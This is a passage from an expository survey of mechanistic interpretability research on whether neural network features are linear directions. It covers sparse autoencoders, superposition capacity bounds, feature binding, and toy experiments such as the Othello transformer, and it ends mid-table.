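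The claim that each atom has one meaning also depends on what counts as one meaning. The concept "dog", for example, can be split into breeds. Smith asks whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, whether one is simpler than the other, and whether a network should give them separate features or treat them as variations of one. He doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. If it doesn't, the claim has no definite truth value, because the number of meanings depends on how finely a person chooses to divide them.

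Smith accepts that some atoms have a clearer single meaning than some neurons, and that is enough for much practical work. The loop counter example is an objection only to the common shortcut of labelling an atom from its top examples alone, which doesn't meet the criteria that Bricken and colleagues set. Avoiding the shortcut takes a lot of work, since someone would have to trace how each atom is used, possibly in several contexts, and a dictionary can have millions of atoms.

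### Six atoms or nine

A dictionary can also list the wrong directions. Smith's example is a network that represents coloured shapes. Suppose it sees one shape at a time, either a circle, a triangle or a square, coloured red, blue or green. Each colour and each shape has its own direction. The six directions are at right angles to each other and have length one, and the network's activation is the sum of the two that apply. The strong hypothesis is true of this network by construction, and the correct dictionary has six entries.

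A sparse autoencoder with enough room could instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination. The atom for "red square" points along red + square. That sum has length √2, or about 1.41, so the atom needs a strength of 1.41 to rebuild it. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, if the slight underestimate of strengths that the penalty causes is left out:

| | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
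|---|---|---|
| Active atoms per input | 2 | 1 |
| Strengths | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The loss is lower with nine atoms, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the combinations. Its simple encoder can detect them. For example, taking the dot product of the input with √2 × (red + square) and subtracting 1.41 gives 1.41 for a red square and 0 for a red circle.

A dictionary with one atom for each of the nine colour-shape combinations does not show that red squares and red circles have something in common. It also generalises worse. If the training data contained no green triangles, this dictionary would have no atom for them, while the six atoms for individual colours and shapes could still represent them. Smith compares this to Funes, a Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this defeats the purpose of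 a number system.

The preference for combinations is general. A sum of pieces can't reach further than the total length of the pieces, so the strengths in any perfect reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation, measured from the autoencoder's offset. A single atom pointing at the activation reaches this minimum. With unlimited width, the loss is therefore lowest when every data point has its own atom, which makes the dictionary a copy of the data. Smith credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with observing that this limit is uninteresting.

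*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the path to that limit. As a sparse autoencoder gets wider, it refines its categories until each ray of data (all activations in one direction from the origin) has its own atom. The paper also finds that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so the answer to the question about dogs and greyhounds may depend on the dictionary's size. Dictionary learning can also make the opposite error. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If all squares in the data were red and all red things were squares, even a narrow dictionary would have one atom for both features, though the network might have a direction for each.

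An obvious remedy is to limit the dictionary's width, and the strong hypothesis seems to offer a way to choose the limit. If a network has a definite set of features, a wide enough dictionary should settle on that set, and the training curves might change visibly when it does. Smith wrote in the comments that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. A later section covers what researchers have measured about splitting in real dictionaries.

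A combined atom may also be the right one. If later layers respond to red octagons as stop signs, and never to red or octagons separately, "red octagon" better describes what the network uses. The loss can't distinguish this case from memorisation, because it contains no information about later layers. In the coloured shapes example, though, the six directions were already there, so the fault is in the dictionary and doesn't count against the strong hypothesis.

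### Which colour goes with which shape

The strong linear representation hypothesis has trouble with inputs that contain two objects, because a sum of feature vectors doesn't show which features belong to which object. A red square and a blue circle give the sum red + square + blue + circle, and so do a red circle and a blue square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a network adds a duck vector to a capybara vector and the result can't show which animal is sitting on the other. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing such relations.

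The dictionary of combinations doesn't solve the problem, because its atoms are sums. Adding the red square and blue circle atoms gives the same vector as adding the red circle and blue square atoms. Given that vector, the encoder worked out above would activate all four atoms at strength 1.41 and reconstruct the activation at twice its length.

A model that can say what colour the square is must therefore have more than the sum. Wattenberg and Viégas survey the mechanisms that researchers have proposed, and the table shows two of them. The numbers for the sum and for each slot stand for red, blue, square and circle, in that order, and those for the products stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle.

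| Encoding | Red square and blue circle | Red circle and blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Slots, one per object | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Products | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

A network can give each object its own slot by storing *Ax* + *By*, where *x* and *y* are the vectors for the first and second objects and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. In the table, these matrices copy the objects into separate coordinates. In a network with superposition, they could be random rotations, which would make the slots overlap, but at nearly right angles. Reading the activation along *A* × red shows whether the first object is red. Attention layers do something similar, because they multiply what they bring from another token by a matrix before adding it.

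Dictionary learning would find each feature twice, once for each slot. With *m* features, the dictionary would have 2*m* entries for two slots and 3*m* for three. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. Every entry is a direction, so slots are compatible with the strong hypothesis, but the dictionary would not show that two entries mean the same thing unless someone worked out the matrices.

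Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a copy of the previous token's vector, rotated by a matrix *A*. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, then in the layer's output *v* represents "this token is toxic" and *Av* represents "the previous token was toxic". A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word, might learn *Av*. Subtracting *Av* would then have little effect if later layers rely mainly on *v*.

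A network could instead represent a pair of objects by multiplying every feature of one by every feature of the other. This distinguishes different pairings, but *m* features now give up to *m*² combinations, or a million for a thousand features. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained. They report that it had separate atoms for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but no single atom for English prepositions in general.

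Many combinations would also be too rare for a dictionary to learn. For example, "inspiring architecture" may be too rare even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough. Wattenberg and Viégas call features that standard methods miss in this way "dark matter." The evidence on whether trained networks use products is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had largely negative results, but there are some indications that recurrent networks use products.

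The mechanism that fits the strong hypothesis worst is the use of identifiers, which involve more than one token. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that some language models appear to mark tokens that belong together with similar vectors in a small subspace of the residual stream. In "a red square and a blue circle", both "red" and "square" might have the vector (0.3, −0.9) in that subspace, while "blue" and "circle" have (−0.7, 0.2). A later layer can find the square's colour by matching these vectors.

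The numbers are arbitrary and could differ in the next sentence, provided that the two pairs stay far apart. Dictionary learning finds directions that recur with a stable role, and Wattenberg and Viégas point out that there may be none here. The relation depends on comparing two activations, so no direction in either one represents "belongs to the square". Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens, where some relations might appear as atoms.

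Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and often based on idealised settings. A transformer can often avoid the problem of tracking which colour belongs to which shape, because every token has its own activation. The token "square" can collect "red" through attention while "circle" collects "blue", and a plain sum of features is then enough for each. The problem returns when one activation has to represent both objects, for example at the end of a prompt that asks about the whole scene. If networks do use products or slots, researchers who knew the scheme could factor a large catalogue of features into a smaller set of basic ones.

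### Existence and completeness

Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees, and his arguments apply only to the guarantees that enumerative safety needs. A large and accurate dictionary could still miss tacit knowledge and relational structure, but this doesn't stop a researcher from finding one worrying direction and checking what it does, or imply that useful directions are absent. Smith thought the success of sparse autoencoders was strong evidence for the weak hypothesis.

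One commenter on Smith's essay argued that features are most likely to be directions where a network both combines several properties and makes decisions about them in the same layer. Properties that combine freely can each have their own part of the space, and a decision between two options draws a boundary with one direction perpendicular to it. The commenter expected features with more dimensions where a network combines properties without having to decide anything. Smith thought it was a fair theoretical argument that directions make decisions easy, but that the number of robust examples was a better reason to believe in them.

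By the end of 2025 he was more confident in his criticism, and wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". He still found one version of the hypothesis defensible, though he doubted it too. In that version, atoms are a network's main internal format, but people may not be able to interpret them. He saw sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration and as approximations, but no longer as a way to find the true variables of a model. How good the approximation can be depends partly on how many features a layer can store and how accurately they can be read back, which is a mathematical question.

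## Mathematical results on storing, reading and recovering features

Suppose a layer has *d* dimensions and a network stores *m* features in it as directions. Superposition lets *m* exceed *d*, and the question is by how much. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that the answer depends on how later layers get the features back out. They separate two claims that researchers, including Elhage and colleagues, had often treated as one:

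- **Linear representation:** the activation *h* is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by the value of its feature, so *h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ.
- **Linear accessibility:** each feature also has a probe vector *b*ᵢ whose dot product with *h* is within some error ε of the true value *z*ᵢ.

Linear representation is about how a network stores its features, and linear accessibility is about whether a single dot product is enough to read each one. In both cases, a feature's value depends only on the text. The results must hold for every input with at most *k* active features, each with a value between −1 and 1.

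### How many dimensions the features need

Linearly represented features need very few dimensions if the decoder can be non-linear. Classical theorems from compressed sensing, the study of rebuilding sparse signals from few measurements, imply that a constant multiple of *k*·log(*m*/*k*) dimensions is enough to recover every feature's value exactly when at most *k* of *m* features are active. The decoder picks the list of feature values that would produce the activation and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This resembles the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder, but the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for every input.

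Reading each feature with a single dot product takes many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that it needs at least order (*k*²/log *k*)·log(*m*/*k*), and that order *k*²·log *m* is enough. For a million features, with natural logarithms and all constants dropped, the formulas give:

| Features active at once (*k*) | Enough for a non-linear decoder | Minimum for linear probes | Enough for linear probes |
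|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

Going from 10 to 20 active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions for the non-linear decoder and quadruples the number that is enough for linear probes. The total number of features matters much less. With 20 active, going from a million features to a billion raises the number of dimensions that is enough for linear probes only from 5,526 to about 8,300. For a fixed number of active features *k*, the number of linearly readable features a layer can hold can therefore grow exponentially with its number of dimensions.

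The table omits constants, so it shows how the requirements grow but not how wide a real layer has to be. With the constants included and an allowed error of 0.5, the construction in the proof needs about 88,000 dimensions for a million features with 20 active. The lower bound also holds only if the allowed error is large enough, which in this example means above 0.2.

### How interference adds up

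Garg and colleagues prove that order *k*²·log *m* dimensions are enough by giving each feature a random vector and using that vector both to write and to read the feature. Every other active feature adds an error to the reading that depends on the overlap between the two features' vectors. If *k* errors can all have the same sign, each has to be smaller than ε/*k* to keep the total below ε. Keeping every overlap below μ takes order (log *m*)/μ² dimensions, and setting μ to ε/*k* gives the factor *k*².

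The proof of the lower bound must show that no arrangement of features and probes does better. It uses an *m* × *m* table of the dot products between each probe vector and each feature vector. The diagonal entries should be close to 1 and all others close to 0. But the vectors have only *d* entries, so the table has at most *d* linearly independent rows, and a theorem by Alon shows that such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large group of features to find a probe that 2*k* other features each disturb by more than ε/*k*. At least *k* of these errors have the same sign, so an input with those *k* features active produces an error above ε.

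The factor *k*² comes from requiring an accurate reading for every combination of features. The errors from different active features usually cancel in part. If 20 random features are active at strength 1 in a layer with 5,500 dimensions, the reading of an absent feature is typically off by √(20/5,500), or about 0.06. But the worst 20 features out of the million could push that reading to about 1.2, as if the absent feature were present. A network that only has to handle ordinary text can therefore pack its features more tightly than the theorem allows. Claims about safety need the stricter requirement because they have to hold on unusual inputs too.

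In a narrow enough layer, even ordinary inputs make many absent features look present. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical error is 0.14, and about 200 absent features would have readings above 0.5, alongside the 20 that are present.

An MLP neuron also adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which removed all the interference in the triangle example when one feature was active. These steps help much less when more features are active. Garg and colleagues considered features that are either present or absent, and required only that each reading fall on the correct side of a threshold. The minimum number of dimensions is still of order (*k*²/log *k*)·log(*m*/*k*). A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate inputs that a threshold on the dot product fails to separate.

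### Reading and writing along different directions

Linear accessibility requires each probe vector to be nearly at right angles to the other features' vectors, but the feature vectors need not be at right angles to each other. For example, suppose a network represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" still recover both values exactly.

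Steering along a probe vector can therefore have side effects. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the probe vector (1, −0.75), which reads "cat" perfectly, raises "cat" by 1.56 but also lowers "happy" by 0.94.

Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which every feature's probe vector is almost at right angles to the vector that writes the feature, while all the writing vectors point in nearly the same direction. This case is impossible if all the vectors have length one and the errors are small. They use it to explain why a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights can differ for the same atom. Researchers had disagreed about which set of weights gives a feature's true direction, but a feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading.

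These theorems answer one possible objection to the strong hypothesis, that a layer has no room for enough directions. They show that the hypothesis is possible but not that it is true, because they prove only that a suitable arrangement of directions exists. They don't show that training finds this arrangement, or that a network with room for more directions won't store some variables along curves. Garg and colleagues leave open how many features a non-linear scheme could hold, so capacity is not yet a reason to prefer either kind of representation.

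### Computing with features in superposition

Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can make a million features readable without the next layer reading them all. A next layer with 5,000 neurons computes only 5,000 dot products, so each neuron has to do something more useful than extract one feature. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network can compute with more features than it has neurons.

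Their main test problem is called Universal-AND. Each of *m* inputs is either 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. As *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes it, one layer of neurons must produce outputs from which a linear readout can compute whether both inputs in any given pair are 1. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer of ordinary size has too few neurons to use a separate one for each pair.

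The same neurons can be reused for different pairs of inputs because each pair produces a different pattern across them. Suppose neuron P computes ReLU(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ − 1) and neuron Q computes ReLU(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₄ − 1). When inputs 1 and 2 are active, both neurons output 1. When inputs 1 and 3 are active, P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. The average of P and Q is 1 for the pair (1, 2) and at most 0.5 for any other pair. The scheme fails when too many inputs are active. For example, inputs 1, 3 and 4 together also make both neurons output 1, just as the pair (1, 2) does.

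Hänni and colleagues extended their construction to a wide range of large logical circuits. A network can carry out every step of such a circuit in superposition if the circuit is sparse enough.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds for computation in which the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. A counting argument shows why computing with features takes more neurons than storing them. If a layer has to connect a million inputs to a million outputs in an arbitrary order, specifying that order takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, the layer needs at least 2.3 million weights, for example about 1,500 neurons with 1,500 weights each. The number of neurons therefore has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of outputs, while the number of dimensions needed to store features,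 with *k* fixed, grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The number of features a layer could store is therefore a poor guide to how many it uses, because the number of weights limits how many useful features the network can compute.

### Why training might produce directions

Capacity theorems assume that features are directions, and several other results try to explain why training would produce such directions. Park and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the softmax, the last step of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities. The softmax gives each pair of words a direction in the last layer, as in the earlier example of "king" and "queen", but it doesn't explain why "king" and "queen" should have the same direction as "man" and "woman".

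The pairs "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" would share a direction if the evidence in a text always shifted the odds of both by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues consider this kind of condition too strict for language. In a text about chess, for instance, the odds of "queen" against "king" are quite different from the odds of "woman" against "man". They therefore looked at gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its prediction error. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, which leaves some freedom in how the vectors are arranged, and they argue that gradient descent tends to settle on a linear arrangement. Their theorem covers the case where the activations are fixed and only the words' unembedding vectors are trained, on one part of the prediction task.

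A small example shows this tendency. Suppose a model sees one text about a woman, with activation (1, 1), and one about a man, with activation (−1, 1). Let *v* be the unembedding of "queen" minus the unembedding of "king", and suppose "queen" is correct for the first text and "king" for the second. If *v* starts at zero, gradient descent moves it by a multiple of (0.5, 0.5) for the first text and (0.5, −0.5) for the second, which adds up to a move along (1, 0). If *v* starts with a nonzero second coordinate, that coordinate shrinks while the first keeps growing. The unembedding of "woman" minus that of "man", trained on the same two activations, also ends up along (1, 0).

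Like the theory of Park and colleagues, this one covers only the last layer. An earlier layer could store a variable along a curve, and the output would be the same if a later, non-linear layer undid this. Elhage and colleagues' argument that neurons also read by dot products gives some reason to expect directions in the middle layers, but it isn't a proof.

The evidence doesn't fit the theory neatly in the last layer either. Lee and colleagues note that researchers found non-linear representations most often in the last layers. In several language models, for example, researchers found numbers arranged along a spiral. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern contrasts between pairs of words, not the overall shape of a set of words.

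Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, offer an explanation of linear representations in classifiers rather than language models. They assume that a set of hidden variables, such as which objects are in an image, generates the data. They also assume that the training task depends on all of these variables and that the network preserves enough information to recover them. Under these assumptions, the map from the hidden variables to the network's activations is linear at the best possible solution, even though the maps from variables to images and from images to activations are both non-linear.

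Klindt and colleagues checked one consequence on a vision model. They added the activation for an image of an elephant to the activation for an image of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the activation for an image of both. Across ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the images pixel by pixel showed no such effect. Ten examples is a small sample, and adding two objects doesn't test every feature the model uses. Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers dispute that there is one true set of hidden variables. If Smith is right that the world has no natural division into simple concepts, the theorem has no definite variables to recover.

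How often facts appear in the training data may also affect whether a model represents them linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues of the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The study found a linear form for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Earlier work had found that a model can learn both kinds well. The link between frequency and linear form is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues treat its cause as an open question.

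### Why training might produce curves

Regularities in language can also favour curved arrangements. The dot products of word vectors such as GloVe approximate a measure of how often words occur together. Suppose this measure depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the year, and is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors with exactly these dot products must lie on a circle, for example at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Moving every season forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged and rotates the vectors by a quarter turn.

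The argument also applies to longer cycles. If the measure for two months depends only on the distance between them around the year, the best low-dimensional vectors for the months have coordinates that follow sine and cosine waves. The months then usually lie on a closed curve. Lee and colleagues list several studies that found circles for days or months in language models. The mathematics is exact for vectors fitted to a table of word statistics, but only suggestive for the middle layers of a transformer. Still, it shows that curves can come from a simple property of the data, without any unusual architecture.

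### When a sparse autoencoder finds the true features

Even if the strong hypothesis is true of some layer, a sparse autoencoder might not find the features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that an activation is a weighted sum of true feature directions and work out what the autoencoder learns. Their autoencoder has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder use the same vectors. They also assume that overlapping features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons.

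Under these assumptions the true directions are an optimal solution, so the autoencoder can learn the correct dictionary. It can still get the strengths wrong. In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. In the other example, three features form a triangle like the one described earlier:

| Arrangement | True strengths | Strengths the autoencoder finds |
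|---|---|---|
| One separate feature and an opposite pair | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Triangle | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

Cui and colleagues call a feature's loss of strength "feature shrinking" and its complete disappearance "feature vanishing". In the first example, feature 2 is the strongest, but shrinking makes it look weaker than feature 1, which would mislead anyone who reads the strengths.

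Superposition accounts for part of this failure. In the first example, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the true strengths, so no decoder could recover the original values. In the triangle, the autoencoder keeps only one of the three features, even though strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would keep two and still rebuild the activation perfectly.

Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery becomes exact as the features become extremely sparse. When each feature is almost always absent, nearly every input has at most one active feature, so no other feature interferes with it. If the dictionary also has exactly as many atoms as there are features, the true directions are the only optimal solution.

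Language models are far from meeting this theorem's conditions. If a model has a million features and 20 are active at a time, each feature is active on only 0.002% of inputs on average, but always alongside 19 others. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive overlap, and a space of *d* dimensions can contain at most 2*d* such directions. Cui and colleagues exceeded that limit in an experiment with 200 features in 20 dimensions, and found that atoms responded to fewer true features as sparsity increased. This supports the general trend, but not exact recovery.

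They conclude that complete separation of features is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. This goes further than the theorems, because the autoencoders in use have biases, which can remove small positive interference. But the lower bound of Garg and colleagues still applies to an encoder that takes a dot product, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. If a network packs its features too tightly for linear probes, such an encoder can't detect all of them reliably, even with a perfect dictionary.

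Cui and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in the loss to dimensions where many features overlap. They do this because the usual loss measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, not how well it recovers the hidden features. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the change raised a score for how well a written description of an atom predicts its activity by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

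### What each type of encoder assumes

The encoder's activation function also affects which features an autoencoder can find. Two common alternatives to the ReLU are JumpReLU, which sets readings at or below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and TopK, which keeps the *K* largest readings and sets the rest to zero.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analysed these encoders by asking which activations make a given atom active. They then designed their own encoder, SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points:

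| Encoder | Activations that make an atom active | Features it can separate | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Features that a flat boundary can separate from all others | Features that need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Wedges that spread out from a point | Features that lie at different angles, all with the same number of dimensions | Features with different numbers of dimensions |
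| SpaDE | Regions around a learned point | Features with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions | Data without such clusters |

For example, suppose three groups of activations lie on one ray, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, and each group means something different. Any flat boundary leaves at least one of the other groups on the same side as the middle group, so no ReLU atom can respond to the middle group alone. TopK with wedges from the origin has the same problem, because all three groups lie at the same angle. An encoder that measures distance from a chosen point can put that point on the ray at distance 2 and respond only near it.

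Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders performed poorly on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, and TopK autoencoders made large errors on clusters with more dimensions than *K*. In their summary *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they conclude that there may be no single best architecture unless it builds in the relevant properties of the data. An autoencoder's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

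SpaDE also treats atoms as points in the activation space instead of directions. Its strengths always add up to 1, so it rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses this distinction between points and directions to sort dictionary methods into two groups. If SpaDE describes a layer better than a standard autoencoder does, that is some evidence against the strong hypothesis for that layer.

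### Reading features in several steps

Another way to improve the encoder is to let it take several steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds an autoencoder around matching pursuit, an established algorithm for sparse signals. The algorithm finds the atom with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that atom scaled by the dot product, and repeats on the remainder.

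In the triangle example, a single pass missed "dog" when "French" had strength 1 and "dog" had strength 0.4. Matching pursuit recovers it:

| Step | Atom chosen | Strength added | Total for French | Total for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | dog | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | French | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 4 | dog | 0.075 | 0.95 | 0.375 |

With more steps the totals approach the true strengths of 1 and 0.4. Each step uses only dot products, but the remainder depends on which atoms the earlier steps subtracted. The result is therefore a non-linear function of the original activation, which lets the method recover features that no single linear probe can read. These features are still linearly represented, because the activation is a sum of feature vectors, but they are not linearly accessible.

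Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchies, in which a general concept such as "animal" has narrower ones beneath it. They expected the directions for concepts at different levels to be at right angles, while those for concepts at the same level could overlap. On artificial data with 20 such concepts, the ReLU autoencoder tended to merge narrow concepts with the general concept above them. Another design built for hierarchies kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. The matching pursuit version recovered both kinds of structure when the overlaps were small or moderate, but lost accuracy when they were large.

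On four vision models, the matching pursuit autoencoder also rebuilt activations more accurately than standard autoencoders with the same number of active atoms. Costa and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that it captures features other encoders miss. They caution that matching pursuit picks the best atom at each step, which does not guarantee the best overall set, and that its assumption about hierarchies may not suit all data.

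A better reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses the extra features, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple. A transformer could imitate matching pursuit over several layers if one layer subtracted a strong feature and a later layer read a weaker one from the remainder. We can't determine from reconstruction accuracy whether transformers do this.

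## Experiments on small networks built as test cases

Capacity theorems prove that a good arrangement of directions exists, but not that training finds it. Researchers can study which arrangements training finds by using small networks, where they choose the features or pick a task whose rules they can write down, then compare the network's activations with the known answer. One clear counterexample in a small network would refute the claim that all features are single directions. However, small networks can't show how common a way of representing features is in large language models, which train on different data and store far more features.

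### Networks that learn superposition

The 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues used networks that compress a list of features and then rebuild it. Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* turns the list *x* into a shorter activation *h*, and the same matrix turns it back, with a bias *b* and a ReLU at the end:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU( *W*ᵀ*h* + *b* )

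Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance, so it mainly determines which features the network stores and how their directions are arranged.

One network was trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

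The smallest version of this trade-off, with two equally important features and one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. The network can keep one feature and always guess the average value of the other. Alternatively, it can store the two features in opposite directions, which rebuilds either one perfectly when it is alone. When both are active, the smaller one disappears and the larger one shrinks by the same amount. If each feature is active on a share *p* of inputs, independently of the other, the average losses are *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for keeping one and *p*²/3 for opposite directions:

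| Inputs on which each feature is active | Loss when keeping one feature | Loss with opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7, so superposition has the lower loss when each feature is active on less than about 57% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size at many levels of sparsity and importance and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as these vary.

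These experiments show that training can produce superposition. They don't test the strong hypothesis, because the formula *h* = *Wx* forces every feature to be a direction. A test would need a network that could also represent features in other ways. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear which results would generalise to real networks, and suspected that the neat polygons were partly specific to their set-up.

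### The Othello network

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 dimensions on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played in each game, not the board or the rules. Yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained without any games starting with one particular move still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the result.

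Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network and 27–29% of the time on an untrained one, so training had added little that a linear probe could read. But non-linear probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers adjusted the activations until a non-linear probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network therefore appeared to represent the board non-linearly and use that representation to predict moves, which would have refuted the strong hypothesis.

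*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) got a different result by probing for a disc's owner instead of its colour. Linear probes for colour never passed 75% accuracy, but those for "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 91% at the earliest layer and 99.6% in later layers. Some of the network's attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network computes the board in these terms.

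Nanda and colleagues also steered the network with the directions they had found. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the mistakes. The average was 2.72 mistakes without any intervention, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' non-linear method, and 0.10 with this simple vector addition.

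Later studies support the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) finds that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on an Othello network with a single layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes the linear representation of the board as established, with accuracy above 99% from the end of the fourth layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to larger model families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that models learn the board, although that is a separate question from whether they store it linearly.

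The Othello network is good evidence for the weak hypothesis, and it shows that a representation can look non-linear when researchers choose the wrong feature. The right feature isn't always as easy to determine. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly, and since Newton's law uses the square, the network may not need to represent distance itself.

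A correct set of board directions doesn't explain the whole network. In the second half of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover every square, which suggests that it doesn't always work out the full board before finding the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Changing the board directions still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

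### Memories stored by size

The best counterexample to the strong hypothesis comes from recurrent networks, which keep everything they remember of earlier tokens in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much each new token overwrites the state. Those with 48 to 1,024 dimensions repeated 95–100% of sequences perfectly.

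Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own part of the state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and a division of the rotated dimensions among the positions. They then replaced one position's dimensions with those from a different sequence and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the new symbol in that position. They ran a similar test for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and a third in which a symbol has the same direction everywhere and only the size of its vector depends on position. The table shows how often each intervention worked:

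| Assumed format | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
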